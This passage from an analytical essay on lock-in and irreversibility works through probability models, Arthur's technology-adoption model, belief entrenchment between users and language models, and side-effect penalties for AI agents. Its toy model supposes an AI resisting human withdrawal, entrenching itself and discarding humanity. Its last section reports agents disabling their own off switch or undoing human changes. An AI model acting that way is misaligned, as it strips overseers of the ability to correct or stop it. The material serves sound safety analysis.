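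MacAskill considers Finnveden and his colleagues' definition the best available, but thinks it makes lock-in just a large amount of predictable path-dependence. The definition doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant", so there is no sharp line between lock-in and lesser effects. In a footnote to Forethought's *Better Futures* series, which includes his essay, he adds that the word "lock-in" caused a lot of confusion while he was drafting. He also worries that the word leads people to underestimate what they could achieve by changing civilisation's trajectory.

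His essay responds to people who think that all effects except extinction "wash out" over time. He argues that extinction is less special than they suppose. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If no intelligent life evolved here again, he estimates a chance of around 50 per cent that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos. Both figures are personal estimates of things nobody has observed. If he is right, extinction locks in the absence of humans but leaves open whether another civilisation replaces them.

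### Probabilities in the four-state model

Adding probabilities to the four-state model can show how these definitions differ. The numbers are invented for illustration. In DEPENDENT, the AI yields with probability 0.7 and resists with probability 0.3. In each period in ENTRENCHED, the AI keeps its hold with probability 0.989, releases it with probability 0.001 and discards humanity with probability 0.01. Humanity withdraws from DEPENDENT at once and, whenever it has supervision, always keeps it.

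These assumptions turn the model into a *Markov chain*, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. MacAskill mentions in a footnote that one could model lock-in as an absorbing state of such a chain. By that test, CATASTROPHE and SUPERVISED are locked in, but ENTRENCHED is not. SUPERVISED qualifies because the world never leaves it under humanity's strategy.

Holding only delays the outcome in ENTRENCHED. The probability of leaving in any period is 0.011, of which release contributes 0.001. The world therefore returns to SUPERVISED with probability 1/11 and ends in CATASTROPHE with probability 10/11. From DEPENDENT, humanity avoids catastrophe if the AI yields, or if the AI resists and later releases its grip:

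0.7 + 0.3 × 1/11 = 8/11

Forethought's definition specifies no measure of uncertainty. One standard measure is *entropy*, which for an outcome with probability p is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The table gives the entropy of whether catastrophe ever happens. With two possible outcomes, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when the outcome is certain, to 1 bit, when both are equally likely.

| State | Probability of avoiding catastrophe | Entropy in bits | Can humanity guarantee safety? |
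|---|---|---|---|
| SUPERVISED | 1 | 0 | yes |
| DEPENDENT | 8/11 (73%) | 0.85 | no |
| ENTRENCHED | 1/11 (9%) | 0.44 | no |
| CATASTROPHE | 0 | 0 | no |

If humanity abandons its strategy once and extends AI authority, it loses its guarantee of safety, and uncertainty rises at the same step from 0 to 0.85 bits. A definition of lock-in that requires uncertainty to fall therefore excludes this point of no return. Uncertainty falls one step later, to 0 bits if the AI yields and to 0.44 bits if it resists. Anyone who waited for the future to become predictable before giving a warning would give it after the guarantee was already lost.

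By contrast, the same step has a large effect in terms of persistent path-dependence, because humanity could easily have kept supervision, the catastrophe would be permanent, and the chance of avoiding it drops from certainty to 8/11. Yet the step makes the outcome harder to predict. MacAskill's remark that lock-in is just a large amount of path-dependence therefore needs a qualification, because path-dependence can also be large when uncertainty rises.

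In ENTRENCHED, the chance that something persists depends on the feature and the period. The AI's rule over a living humanity has a 90 per cent chance of lasting another ten periods, a 33 per cent chance of lasting 100, and a chance of about one in 64,000 of lasting 1,000. Humanity's lack of any move is much more durable because it continues after catastrophe, and it lasts for ever with probability 10/11, or about 91 per cent. It is not strictly locked in, because release is possible. A probabilistic definition would count it as locked in with a threshold of 90 per cent but not 95 per cent.

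### Whether humanity's own choices count as uncertain

The entropy in SUPERVISED is zero only because the calculation assumes that humanity will always keep supervision. An outside observer might be less confident. Suppose that whenever the world is in SUPERVISED, humanity extends AI authority with probability q and otherwise renounces the idea for ever. As before, it withdraws from DEPENDENT at once. Let s be the probability of catastrophe from SUPERVISED and d the probability from DEPENDENT. A spell of dependence ends in catastrophe with probability 3/11 and otherwise returns the world to SUPERVISED, where humanity chooses again. This gives two equations:

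s = qd

d = 3/11 + (8/11)s

Solving them gives s = 3q/(11 − 8q).

| Probability of extending authority (q) | Catastrophe from SUPERVISED | Catastrophe from DEPENDENT | Entropy in SUPERVISED | Entropy in DEPENDENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 27% | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 43% | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 71% | 79% | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Extending authority raises uncertainty in the first two rows and lowers it in the third. When q is 0.9, catastrophe is already the more likely outcome in SUPERVISED, and extending authority makes it even more likely. In the last row, humanity extends authority again after every escape, so catastrophe is certain in the long run and the step does not change the uncertainty. Observers who agree about the AI and about what each player can do could still disagree about whether this step reduces uncertainty.

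Forethought's well-informed observer does not quite remove the difficulty. Such an observer would predict humanity's choices as far as anyone could, which suits a historian comparing civilisations. But a government deciding whether to extend AI authority can't treat a forecast of its own decision as fixed, because it needs to compare the consequences of each option. If it expects to withdraw at once and never extend authority again, it is comparing certain safety with a chance of 8/11.

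The definition is also unclear about whether lock-in requires uncertainty to fall on average or along the course that events actually take. When q is 0.5, the entropy before humanity's choice is 0.75 bits. Afterwards it is 0 if humanity renounces the idea and 0.99 if it extends authority, which averages about 0.49. Learning the result of a choice never raises entropy on average, but a particular result can raise it, as extending authority does here.

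The 0.7 for the AI's behaviour is similarly ambiguous. It might be the chance that the AI yields on each occasion, or it might represent our ignorance about whether we have built an AI that always yields or one that always resists. Under the second interpretation, the 0.85 bits in DEPENDENT are only our own uncertainty. An observer who knew which AI we had built would find 0 bits if it always yields and 0.44 if it always resists. One successful withdrawal would also show that later ones will succeed, whereas under the first interpretation it would leave the odds for the next attempt unchanged.

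### A third of the variance

In Forethought's 2025 essay, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

Variance measures how widely possible values are spread, as the average squared distance from their mean. By the law of total variance, today's variance is the sum of two parts. The first is the variance that will remain in 2100, averaged across all the ways the century might go. The second is the variance in what people will by then expect the future to be worth. MacAskill's estimate concerns the first part, and it implies that the century's events account for about a third of today's variance.

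In the model, if a future without catastrophe is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0, the variance in DEPENDENT is 24/121. After the AI responds, the remaining variance is 0 if it yielded and 10/121 if it resisted, or 3/121 on average, so a single response removes seven-eighths of the variance. A claimed reduction of a third in a century is modest by comparison, though it would be remarkable for a civilisation that might last millions of years.

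MacAskill presents the figure as his own view and supports it with arguments about how features of society could come to last, but he gives no calculation, distribution of outcomes or scale of value. Two people who expect the same events this century could disagree widely about how much the variance will fall if they use different scales. For example, if one future in a thousand is worth 1,000 and all the others are worth 0 or 1, nearly all the variance comes from the rare excellent future. Finding out whether an ordinary future will be worth 0 or 1 would then remove less than a thousandth of the variance.

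### Surviving repeated risks

Anything that lasts has to survive one year after another. Let r₁ be the chance that an arrangement ends in its first year, r₂ the chance that it ends in its second year if it survives the first, and so on, with every risk below 1. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n years is

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

The chance of surviving forever is greater than zero if and only if the risks have a finite sum. Because 1 − r is never greater than e⁻ʳ, the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks, which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, then from some year onwards the remaining risks add up to less than one half, so an arrangement that reaches that year has a more than one-half chance of surviving forever. The chance of reaching that year is also positive, because every earlier risk was below 1.

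If humanity or a tyranny has a constant 0.1 per cent risk of ending each year, it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years and about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent a year but halves every century, the yearly risks add up to 0.1 in the first century, 0.05 in the second and 0.2 over all time, leaving about an 82 per cent chance of surviving for ever.

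MacAskill describes how a regime might lower its own risks. Suppose the leaders of a world government are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make themselves very likely to last another 20, and use those 20 years to secure another 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*, by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine extends life expectancy faster than they age. At the outset, the leaders need only enough control to survive until they can get more, so the point of no return may come well before the technology for permanent control exists. MacAskill thinks somebody could probably start on such a course today.

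In his footnotes, he gives the condition for success in continuous time. The regime has a positive chance of lasting for ever only if its total risk is finite, which requires the yearly risk to fall faster than 1/t, where t is the time elapsed. His own example might not meet this condition. Suppose "very likely" means 95 per cent at every stage. Each stage lasts twice as long as the one before, so the yearly risk falls, but only about as fast as 1/t. Every stage still adds a 5 per cent risk, so the regime will eventually end. For it to have a chance of lasting for ever, the risk per stage must also fall. If it halved each time, from 5 per cent to 2.5 and so on, the regime would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

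The weaker version may still be enough for practical purposes. With a constant 95 per cent chance of surviving each stage, the regime would have about a 42 per cent chance of lasting a million years (17 stages) and about a 15 per cent chance of lasting a trillion (37 stages). Finnveden and his colleagues count values that persist for millions of years as locked in, so a regime that fails the test for lasting for ever could still have a substantial chance of meeting theirs.

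Escape velocity is hard to distinguish from an ordinary spell of power. Hitler planned a "Thousand-Year Reich", but it lasted twelve years. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may turn out to have achieved escape velocity. The liberal values in their constitution have lasted about 250 years, and AI systems might enforce institutions based on them. Whether this happens depends on a race to build superintelligence that the founders could not have foreseen.

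### Why the risks might fall

In Forethought's 2025 essay, MacAskill argues that society could settle into a lasting state even though past regimes and values have kept changing. He compares this to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still settles in one slot. He expects AI to weaken the main causes of change. Rulers might live indefinitely or choose their successors' preferences. People might alter their own minds, and a religious zealot, for example, could make a belief immune to all future evidence. Disruption from outside could also decline, because a civilisation that had discovered every important technology would face no new inventions, and a world government would face no foreign rivals.

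The evidence about death, one of these causes, is mixed. Forethought's 2023 paper cites Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. If so, most of the risk to a dictator's rule comes from other causes, and immortality would do little to prolong that rule unless those risks fell too.

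Another possible cause of persistence is *defence-dominance*, in which defending territory is much easier than conquering it. MacAskill thinks that star systems may be defensible enough for the first owners to keep them indefinitely. He adds in a footnote that this alone would not amount to lock-in, because ideas could still spread between owners, so values could keep changing even if ownership did not.

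Even the best-prepared regime would still face some risks. Finnveden and his colleagues think alien civilisations are the most likely cause of lock-in ending, since a regime that dominates Earth might meet a stronger power in space. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they say their arguments robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent. That figure, like their main claim, is about whether such stability is feasible, not how likely it is to happen.

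The same arithmetic applies to becoming locked in. If society had a fixed chance each year of entering some stable state, it would almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1 per cent a year, the probability of entering one within 1,000 years would be 63 per cent. To have any chance of avoiding lock-in for ever, a society would have to keep reducing the yearly chance fast enough that the sum over all years was finite. Finnveden and his colleagues observe that if stable states ever became permanently unlikely, some minimal stabilisation would probably have happened already. A society that always stayed open to change would need something durable to keep it that way.

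### When many small risks add up

*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* applies the formula for repeated risks to the number of things that AI systems do. Wesley Shu and Peng Wei consider N actions in one period, each with its own probability of contributing to an irreversible loss. If the actions are independent given the state of the system, the probability of at least one such loss is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

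Their proposition concerns "decision-energy density", the product of how often AI systems make decisions, how large the effects are and how widely they spread. They assume that N grows with this density and that the average risk per action stays above a fixed positive floor. They conclude that P rises with the density, even if every action is low-risk. Shu and Wei want to warn organisations against mistaking a low error rate for a low total risk. The warning is sound, since 10,000 independent actions, each with a 0.01 per cent risk of causing a loss, have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one.

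As stated, however, the proposition is false. Suppose 100 actions with a risk of 1 per cent each become 200 actions with a risk of 0.4 per cent each. The average risk stays above a floor of 0.1 per cent and the number of actions doubles, but P falls from 63 to 55 per cent. Shu and Wei prove the case for equal, fixed risks and say that the general case follows by monotonicity. It does if the risks of existing actions stay the same as new actions are added, but not if safeguards improve as the system grows.

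The floor does support the weaker conclusion that total risk can't stay low if the number of actions, N, increases without limit. Total risk P can fall for a while, but it can never be less than 1 − (1 − floor)ᴺ, which approaches 1 as N grows. This conclusion depends on the floor, because without it the risk per action could be 0.1 divided by N, and the total would stay at about 10 per cent however many actions there were.

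Computer engineers can sometimes make the risk per operation fall fast enough. If each of several computers makes an error 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote among three of them is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and among five about 0.001 per cent. Forethought's 2023 paper explains that the hardware needed to keep the total error rate constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. But voting does not help when every computer has the same fault, as when copies of an AI model all misunderstand an instruction in the same way.

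Shared faults also complicate the assumption of independence. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a hidden flaw that gives each action a 1 per cent risk of causing a loss, and is otherwise harmless. The average risk per action is 0.1 per cent. If 1,000 actions each carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one loss would be 63 per cent. With the shared flaw, it is about 10 per cent, because a loss is almost certain if the model is flawed and impossible if it isn't. Shu and Wei's formula is correct for a known state, but somebody who doesn't know whether the model is flawed has to average over both possibilities.

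Over many periods, the floor has a stronger consequence than Shu and Wei's proposition mentions. If AI systems take at least one action in every period, the risk in each period is at least as high as the floor, so the risks have no finite sum. If the periods are also independent, an irreversible loss is certain to happen eventually. The limits on AI authority that Shu and Wei recommend could prevent this only by reducing the risk toward zero fast enough to keep the sum finite. Their theorem about those limits concerns who keeps control, and they acknowledge that it does not show AI systems to be harmless. They assume the floor without estimating it, and leave calibrating their propositions to later work on particular sectors.

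## How feedback produces lock-in

An arrangement can last forever only if its yearly risk of ending falls fast enough, and feedback can make that risk fall. In a feedback loop, a state of affairs strengthens its own causes. For example, the more people use a technology, the more reason others have to choose it. Lock-in can then develop even if no rule prevents anyone from leaving.

For example, suppose the AI in the four-state model always yields in DEPENDENT, so humanity can return to SUPERVISED whenever it chooses. Humanity has a 20 per cent chance of withdrawing in the first year, but every year of dependence halves this chance, because people gradually lose the skills they would need to manage without AI. Humanity then has about a 65 per cent chance of never withdrawing, although a path back to supervision exists every year.

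### Two technologies and an accident of timing

The best-known model of this process comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. His *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) shows that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily the best. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), sets out the model in detail.

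Two technologies, A and B, each become more valuable as more people adopt them, which economists call *increasing returns*. People arrive one at a time, choose whichever technology has the higher payoff for them at that moment, and keep it. Other things being equal, half of them (type R) prefer A and the other half (type S) prefer B. The payoffs below are invented for illustration.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
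|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + 2 for each user of A | 5 + 2 for each user of B |
| Type S | 5 + 2 for each user of A | 10 + 2 for each user of B |

Suppose ten people arrive in this order:

| Arrival | Type | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10 | 5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | S | 7 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | R | 12 | 7 | A | 1 |
| 4 | R | 14 | 7 | A | 2 |
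| 5 | S | 11 | 12 | B | 1 |
| 6 | R | 16 | 9 | A | 2 |
| 7 | R | 18 | 9 | A | 3 |
| 8 | S | 15 | 14 | A | 4 |
| 9 | S | 17 | 14 | A | 5 |
| 10 | S | 19 | 14 | A | 6 |

The eighth person would prefer B if both technologies had the same number of users, but A's lead outweighs that preference. From then on everybody chooses A, and every choice increases the lead. If the same ten people had arrived with three of type S first, B would have led by three and all ten would have chosen it.

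Until one technology leads by three, the lead rises or falls by one with equal probability with each adopter. A lead of three is an absorbing barrier, and the market reaches one after nine adopters on average. A's chance of winning is the distance from the starting point to B's barrier divided by the distance between the two barriers, which is one half here. If type S preferred B by 11 points instead of 5, A would need a lead of six to win them over, and its chance would fall to one third.

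Someone who knew all the payoffs but not the order in which adopters arrived could predict that one technology would take over, but couldn't predict which one. Arthur calls such a process *non-ergodic*, meaning that early chance events do not average out. This result depends on increasing returns. If each technology became less attractive with use, people would move to whichever was behind, and the two would end up with nearly equal shares. Both can also survive if the benefits of further adoption level off before either takes over.

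Everyone can end up adopting an inferior technology even without chance events. Suppose people with the same preferences choose in turn between A, which is worth 10 plus 1 for each previous user, and B, which is worth 8 plus 3 for each previous user. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever chooses B. If everyone had chosen B, the third person would have received 14 instead of 12, and later people would have gained even more.

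A subsidy of 3 for the first person would have been enough to make B win. After 100 people have chosen A, the next person would need a subsidy of more than 102 to choose B. Arthur concludes that small subsidies cannot revive an excluded technology, but a large one can make it displace the dominant technology. Lock-in in his model is therefore strict only while the payoffs follow the same rule, and someone with enough money can change the payoffs.

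Arthur simplifies the model by assuming that people cannot delay their choice, that their payoffs depend only on past adoption, and that no company owns or promotes either technology. He argues in the 1989 article that expectations can make lock-in worse, since people may choose a technology because they expect others to.

### Do markets really keep inferior technologies?

Arthur's examples include the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes designed in 1873 to stop his machine's typing bars from jamming. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout, and other manufacturers copied it. August Dvorak invented a layout in 1932 that was reportedly 35 per cent faster, but it never replaced QWERTY.

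The economists Stephen Margolis and Stan Liebowitz dispute this interpretation of such cases. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History* distinguishes three claims that people make when they say history matters. The weakest is that early events affected the outcome, which may still be a good one. A stronger claim is that people now regret the outcome, although nobody could have known better at the time. The strongest is that people could have recognised and achieved a better outcome but did not. Margolis and Liebowitz accept that the two weaker forms are common but argue that the strongest depends on implausible assumptions. In a later survey (Margolis and Liebowitz, 1998), they found no empirical support for inferior lock-in in private markets. They added that less is known about lock-in outside markets, where many of the institutions and values in arguments about AI belong.

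The economic historian Paul David, who made QWERTY famous among economists, answered the sceptics in a conference paper, *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999). His colleague Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not yet found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David thinks this test is circular, because it assumes that markets would correct any failure and then treats the absence of a correction as evidence that nothing failed. The most profitable choice for one firm, given what everyone else already uses, may differ from the best choice for everyone together. He also asks why critics of markets must prove that the losses are large when the sceptics have not proved that they are small.

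McCloskey's test is more informative about keyboards than about railway gauges. A company that retrained its own typists would keep much of the benefit of faster typing, so its failure to switch is some evidence that the benefit is small. A railway's failure to switch gauges would reveal little. As the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains, a gauge is more valuable to a railway when more connecting railways use it, so a single railway might lose by switching even if all would gain by switching together.

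The history of railway gauges also suggests that lock-in can be deliberate. Klein (2010), in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, quotes Dan Bogart's review of Doug Puffert's book on the subject. According to Bogart, the people involved lacked perfect foresight, but they understood the feedback and tried to use it to lock in the gauge they preferred. It remains unclear how efficient the results were.

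Much of this dispute concerns whether the outcome was bad, not whether it lasted. In *Path Dependence, Its Critics and the Quest for 'Historical Economics'*, David defines path dependence by non-ergodicity and treats market failure separately. He argues in his 1999 reply that to show path dependence, a historian must show that several distinct paths were open, that each would have been stable, and that whatever selected one of them had little to do with the consequences that matter now. To show inefficiency, the historian must also argue that the feedback prevented prices from guiding people to the best path. David concedes that keyboards and gauges are unusually stable. He writes that in most of history, cultural, political and physical events disrupt such arrangements more often.

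### How people and a language model can mislead each other

Beliefs can spread through a similar loop. Suppose Anna tells a chatbot that some quantity is about 50, and its developer trains the next version on conversations that include hers. When she later asks that version about the quantity, its estimate partly reflects her own. If she treats this as independent confirmation, she becomes more confident without having learned anything, and her more confident statements go into the next round of training.

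Tianyi Alex Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues model this loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. N agents try to estimate an unknown number. One is a language model and the other N − 1 are people. At every step, each person makes a new measurement with some random error, then forms an estimate by combining the average of all their own measurements with the language model's latest estimate. The language model combines the estimates of all the people, who do not talk to one another.

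Each recipient combines estimates using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, which gives more weight to more confident estimates. Confidence is the reciprocal of an estimate's variance. The recipient also multiplies the sender's confidence by a trust factor, which is λ₁ when the language model learns from a person and λ₂ when a person learns from the language model.

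To see when the loop takes over, suppose each person starts with one unit of confidence. The language model adds up what it receives and gets (N − 1)λ₁ units. Each person then takes λ₂ times that amount, which is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. One round trip has therefore multiplied the original unit by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this multiplier is below 1, the double-counted confidence fades and everyone eventually learns the true value. If it is above 1, that confidence grows exponentially, while the confidence people gain from new measurements grows only in proportion to time. New evidence soon has almost no influence, and the group becomes ever more certain of roughly what it believed early on. The researchers call this the irreversible entrenchment of a belief.

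The researchers ran 15 simulations at each of three values of the multiplier. At 0.9, the groups converged on the truth. At 1.0, they still moved toward it but became overconfident. At 1.1, every group settled on a false value. The researchers also prove that lock-in can occur when trust differs between people and changes over time, as long as trust changes slowly and the multiplier always exceeds 1 by a fixed margin.

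How easily a group reaches the threshold depends on whether trust stays the same as the group grows. If it does, a large group needs little trust. With 101 agents, trust of 0.1 in each direction gives 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, and lock-in needs only slightly more than that. But the researchers note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, so a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If a language model averaged people's confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the multiplier would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to count the language model's confidence at more than its stated value, whatever the group's size.

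Above the threshold, the theorem gives zero probability of settling on exactly the right value, so "false" includes a belief that is wrong only in the tenth decimal place. (As printed, the theorem refers to the average of a person's own measurements, which always converges to the truth, but the proof concerns the combined estimate.) If 100 people make independent measurements and the multiplier is 1.1, the model's equations imply a typical final error of only about 1.5 per cent of the error in a single measurement.

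The loop is more dangerous if everyone's early evidence was misleading in the same way, because it would preserve a large error. The model also assumes that the true value never changes. If it did change after the group had become certain, the loop would keep the group at its old estimate even though each person's own measurements indicated a different value.

### Evidence from simulated and real conversations

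The researchers also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 people and an "authority" they consulted. The topics were four opinions from a Reddit debating forum, including whether population decline is good for young people. In each round, the authority read the group's beliefs and gave its own view, and then the simulated people updated theirs. A larger model placed every belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

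On all four topics the group converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In one case the beliefs began in two opposing clusters with a mean near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. The result held across eight runs. However, the instructions described the authority as an expert and required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance, without calling the issue complex. This may partly explain why they converged on extreme views. The simulated people also received no new evidence, so the simulations do not show whether evidence would have changed their minds.

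To study real conversations, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. After removing 97,809 conversations that looked automated, they focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. They measured diversity by how far apart these concepts were in a tree that grouped similar concepts together.

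Diversity fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The researchers then tested whether the trend changed when the website switched to a new version of a model. At all three switches with enough data, diversity began to fall faster or rise more slowly, a statistically significant change. For one of them, the switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, other measures of diversity gave ambiguous results.

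A further analysis followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for time, language and other factors. Each new version was associated with lower diversity on all six combinations of measure and data, but only two of the six results were statistically significant. For the main measure, which covered 181 users, the p-value was 0.07. That effect was about an eighth of the residual standard deviation, and the two significant effects were about a seventh. These small changes could add up over many versions, or could fade.

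The researchers call this early evidence and say they do not know why diversity fell. New versions of a model may differ in ability as well as training data, and people may use a better model for different tasks. The conversations also show what people wrote about rather than what they believed. Someone who asks only about abortion law for a month may be writing an essay on it.

A fall in diversity can serve as an early warning of lock-in, since a population that converges on one belief must lose diversity first. But even a definite fall would not show irreversibility, because the data follow only one course of events, and diversity might recover if people stopped using the models or read something else.

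Experiments with people could establish causes more directly. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* cites several in which AI reduced the diversity of people's opinions or amplified their biases, but notes that they used artificial tasks, such as sorting images into two categories. The paper proposes randomised trials in everyday use, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

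### Delegation that spreads

People may also become locked into relying on AI without checking its work. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's payoff rule to this case. In Arthur's rule, a technology's payoff is a fixed amount plus r for each user. Hila replaces the fixed amount with quality divided by effort:

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn

Here n is the number of people who delegate, P(n) is the quality of the results, C is the effort required, and r is the benefit of doing as others do. Quality may rise with n at first, but past some level of use it falls because errors go undetected and people lose the ability to judge the results. The formula's condition that quality always falls as n rises therefore holds only past that level.

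Hila argues that once most users had stopped checking, careful users would be at a disadvantage if they continued, and so would come under pressure to delegate. This *delegation lock-in* could later break down if errors became common enough. The paper also describes two less gloomy outcomes, one in which a persistent minority keeps checking and another in which institutions impose standards. It argues for these outcomes rather than deriving them from the equation.

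The equation can produce either lock-in or its opposite, depending on how the benefit of doing as others do compares with the loss of quality. Suppose C is 1 and each new user lowers quality by 0.5. If r is 1, each new user raises everyone's payoff by 0.5, so delegation becomes more attractive even as the results get worse. If r is 0.2, each new user lowers the payoff by 0.3, and people eventually have reason to stop delegating. Hila does not estimate the benefit or the loss.

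Hila also describes the choice between delegating and checking as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person does better by delegating, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone checked. Getting everyone to check for a year would not be enough, because each person would still gain by delegating again. Society would need lasting rules that changed the payoffs. In Arthur's model, by contrast, either technology can become dominant, and once enough people have switched, the new choice sustains itself. Hila's treatment of small groups choosing whether to disclose their use of AI is closer to Arthur's model, because each member does best by doing what the others do, so either habit can become established.

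### What happens when the feedback stops

A model of lock-in should specify what would happen to the locked-in state if someone cut the feedback loop or there were an outside shock. If the state would quickly disappear without the loop, people who can break the loop can still change course.

In Arthur's model, lock-in persists if new adoptions stop adding benefits, but it can end if the advantage already built up is also removed. After the ten arrivals in the example, A has eight users and B has two. If further adoption added nothing to either technology, a person of type S would still get 21 from A and 14 from B, so A would keep winning. But if an adapter gave everyone the benefit of all ten users whichever technology they chose, people of type S would return to B at once. Without the adapter, a subsidy for B would have to exceed 7 to attract a person of type S and 17 to attract one of type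 R, and both amounts rise by 2 with each new user of A while the feedback continues.

In the model of people and a language model, entrenched beliefs are much easier to undo. If all trust fell to zero, each person's belief would return at the next step to the average of their own measurements, which would by then be close to the truth. If trust fell only partway, recovery would take longer. For example, if the multiplier were 1.1 for 200 round trips and lower trust then reduced it to 0.9, the excess confidence would take about 180 more round trips to shrink to its original size. So the entrenchment is irreversible only while trust stays high. Real people may recover less easily, because they often forget which of their beliefs rest on their own evidence.

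If one of the 100 people stopped trusting the language model, that person would escape the feedback loop, but the multiplier for the others would fall only from 1.1 to about 1.09. A developer could break the loop for everyone by stopping the model from learning from its users' beliefs. To test whether people's views can recover, an experiment could let a group and a chatbot influence each other, then cut the connection for some participants and give others strong contrary evidence. If their views soon changed, the earlier convergence would not have been lock-in.

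Lost abilities are harder to recover than beliefs. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that once human institutions fall below some level of competence, rebuilding them becomes infeasible, because it must compete for resources with urgent crises and with AI systems that already perform well. In Sahoo's simulations this happens within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards, but these figures depend on assumptions about how institutions behave.

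In the example at the start of this section, each year of dependence halved humanity's chance of withdrawing. If the loss of skills stopped after ten years, the yearly chance would stay at about 0.02 per cent, and humanity would wait about 5,000 years on average to return to supervision. Ending the feedback would prevent further decline but would not restore the chance already lost. People could shorten the wait by relearning the lost skills, if someone or something could still teach them.

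## Irreversibility as lost options and lost value

Two irreversible steps can differ greatly in what they destroy. The EF test checks only whether some condition q has become unreachable, so it cannot compare the loss of one option with the loss of nearly all of them. It also does not detect when an option stays open but becomes a thousand times less likely, as the return to supervision did after ten years of lost skills. Grading such losses requires measuring what people or machines could do before and after the step.

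### Counting the states within reach

Designers of AI agents met this problem on a small scale. An agent that learns by *reinforcement* (trial and error with numerical rewards) may break a vase on its way across a room if its reward does not depend on vases. One remedy is to penalise the agent whenever it can no longer restore its starting state. But Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that this penalty is the same whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred.

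Their alternative, *relative reachability*, compares the agent's current state s with a baseline state b. Let R(x; y) be the highest probability of ever getting from x to y that any policy can achieve. (Another version also counts slow routes for less.) With n states in total, the penalty is the average loss of reachability:

d(s; b) = (1/n) × the sum over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

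States that have become easier to reach contribute zero, so gains cannot offset losses.

In one test, an agent on a small grid has to push a box aside to reach its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck. A slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent can still move it. Neither route allows the agent to restore the exact starting state, so the simpler penalty is the same for both. Agents trained with that penalty pushed the box into the corner. Agents trained with relative reachability took the longer route, because a box in a corner rules out more arrangements. The researchers present this as a proof of concept. They set the strength of each penalty by trying several values and keeping whichever best served the designer's true preferences, which the designer of a real system usually cannot measure.

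The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that people make. In a toy simulation of a sushi restaurant, agents took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. Some agents that earned a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt then put it back to break, as it would have without them.

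Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer to ask what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, and they project both outcomes forward to catch delayed effects. Even this fails when doing nothing is disastrous. If a self-driving car on a winding road would crash as soon as it stopped steering, it gets no extra penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Similarly, if competition would have extended AI authority over a society anyway, extending it on purpose destroys no options compared with doing nothing.

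In 2019, Alexander Turner and colleagues built on relative reachability with *attainable utility*, which replaces the list of states with a list of goals. It penalises any change, up or down, in how well the agent could achieve each goal. Penalising gains can matter for safety. Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures on agents that could disable their own off switch, using never acting as the baseline. The agents disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses, but not when it also covered gains. However, an agent penalised for gains may also avoid making improvements.

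### Rewards that no policy can regain

Losing a state matters little if something equally good replaces it. A city rebuilt after a fire may be as good to live in as before, even though the old buildings are permanently lost.

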